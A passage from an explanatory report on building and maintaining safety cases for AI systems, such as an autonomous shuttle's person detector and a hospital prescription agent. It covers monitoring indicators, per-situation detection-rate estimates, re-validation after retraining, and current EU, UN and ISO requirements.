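The fleet needs 50 days to collect 1,000 demands. A detector that just meets its limit misses one person in that time on average, and reaches the threshold of four misses by chance in about 2% of 50-day periods. It reaches the threshold in 73% of periods if its miss rate rises fivefold, but in only 14% if the rate doubles. The operator might therefore not notice a doubled miss rate for most of a year.

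The third indicator has a threshold of one because the fleet's budget of 10⁻⁵ per demand allows only about 0.07 failures a year. A single event in the first year would be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

These indicators respond only after something has gone wrong. Hawkins and colleagues suggest also watching for gradual deterioration, which can give earlier warning. For example, the operator could record how far away each person is when the detector first reports them. If the average falls from 20 metres to 16 over a winter, the engineers can look for the cause before the detector misses anyone.

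The operator should agree on thresholds and responses before the service starts, because after an alarm, with passengers waiting, it is tempting to conclude that the threshold was too strict.

### Estimating performance by situation

A single count for the whole fleet can hide a problem that occurs only in certain conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that divides the operating domain into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keeps a separate estimate for each. If the detector has found *r* people and missed *s* in a situation, then

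estimated detection rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Without any data, the estimated rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. As results come in, the estimate approaches the observed rate and the uncertainty approaches zero. If the vehicle can't tell which situation it is in, the method divides each result between the possible situations. For example, if the vehicle is 80% confident that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

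Herd and colleagues first simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged on those rates, with more uncertainty left in the rare situations. They then trained a common type of object detector on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the labelled people it found in the validation images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated rate | Uncertainty |
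|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

These rates count every labelled person in single images, so they are not comparable with the shuttle's limit of one missed person in 1,000 demands. The differences between situations matter more than the pooled figure, which looks precise but hides the poor performance in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, they got the same overall rate of 0.653 but with 21 times the uncertainty, because this figure reflects how little data some situations have.

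They suggest either restricting operation in fog at dawn and dusk or collecting more data in those conditions. Restricting operation from the start seems right. If the true rate were 65%, the chance of finding five or fewer of 22 people would be less than one in 10,000, assuming the 22 people did not all appear in the same few images.

The starting assumption matters only where data are scarce. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 moved the estimate for fog to 0.217 or 0.283, but hardly changed the estimate for clear days. Mislabelled situations are a bigger problem. When Herd and colleagues mislabelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly. They regard this mainly as a loss of detail, but in a safety case the error is dangerous because it makes the hardest situation look easier than it is.

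The method also needs a lot of data. To bring the estimated failure rate down to one in 1,000, the shuttle needs 998 demands in each situation without a miss. With three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and low sun, there are eight situations and about 8,000 demands. With ten conditions, there are 1,024 situations and more than a million demands. The shuttle's developers should therefore choose a few conditions that clearly affect the detector. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth. They also acknowledge that the method can't account for situations nobody has defined, and that it gives old results the same weight as new ones even if performance has drifted.

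### After retraining or a model update

Suppose the developers retrain the detector to recognise mobility scooters. It is tempting to test only whether it now finds scooters, but the new model may respond differently to everyone else. In an impact analysis, the developers mark every item of evidence that involved the old detector and follow the arrows of the argument up to the claims it supports:

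| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Braking tests, stop-circuit tests and proofs about the lidar monitor's software | Still valid |
| The detector's failure rate and the comparison with its compressed version | Repeat |
| Limits for activations and confidence scores | Recalculate, because the new model produces different values |
| Tests of how often the detector and the lidar miss the same person | Choose new trials, because the new detector may fail in different situations |
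| Counts for the safety performance indicators | Start again from zero |

The activation limits are easy to forget because the software that applies them has not changed. With the old limits, the check might reject half of all images or accept almost all of them.

The new detector can first run in shadow mode, in which it receives the same images as the old one but can't influence the shuttle. At 20 demands a day, the fleet would collect 3,000 real demands in 150 days. The developers can compare the two versions person by person and keep using the old detector if the new one is worse.

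Owners of systems built on a language model may not know when the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that another company often maintains the model and may update it outside the owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the approved version is still in use. They propose software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, a validator for government bodies or accredited third parties, and a register of approved versions.

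The hospital with the prescription agent should have a contract that guarantees a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It can also have the agent draft prescriptions for the same 200 stored cases every night. If two or three drafts usually differ from the previous night's but 15 differ one morning, staff should hold all new prescriptions until they know why.

### What laws and standards now require

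The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on the subject. Its duties for "high-risk" systems overlap with much of what a safety case covers, though it does not require a safety case by name. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

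These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028 (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). The hospital's agent would fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device. Systems already on the market before these dates are largely exempt. However, a significant design change afterwards brings them fully under the rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so an impact analysis may need legal as well as engineering review.

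One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the EU's request and published in its Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Companies designing logging or human oversight now have to interpret the Act themselves.

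Article 2 of the Act excludes vehicles under EU type approval from most of these duties, although Paul, Weiss also list vehicles among the products with the 2028 date. The Commission must take the duties into account when it writes vehicle rules. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require the manufacturer to have a safety management system and to provide documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

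New UN rules for automated driving go further and make the safety case central. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, meet credibility criteria for their tests, record safety-relevant data and monitor performance in service. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

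The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that apply the UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. The global regulation, which the United States, Canada and China supported, does not provide for mutual recognition. China is writing a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft rules set no single performance figure. This leaves manufacturers free to choose their own designs, but the result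 depends heavily on how critically authorities read the safety cases. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft while it was being prepared for a meeting in September 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles, and it helps with the safety argument itself. It covers how to structure and evaluate the argument, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to re-evaluate the argument periodically during operation. It also provides for a retrained model to be validated and approved again before it goes back into vehicles. It leaves hazard analysis to other standards, so a developer can't use it alone.

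The other document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the general guidance in the earlier technical report on functional safety and AI into requirements for all industries. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists three uses that the requirements part covers: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The shuttle has examples of all three if its developers use AI to help verify the lidar monitor. The comment period for the draft worked examples closed on 11 April 2026. Drafts can change before publication, so an assessor should not accept conformity with one as a substitute for evidence.
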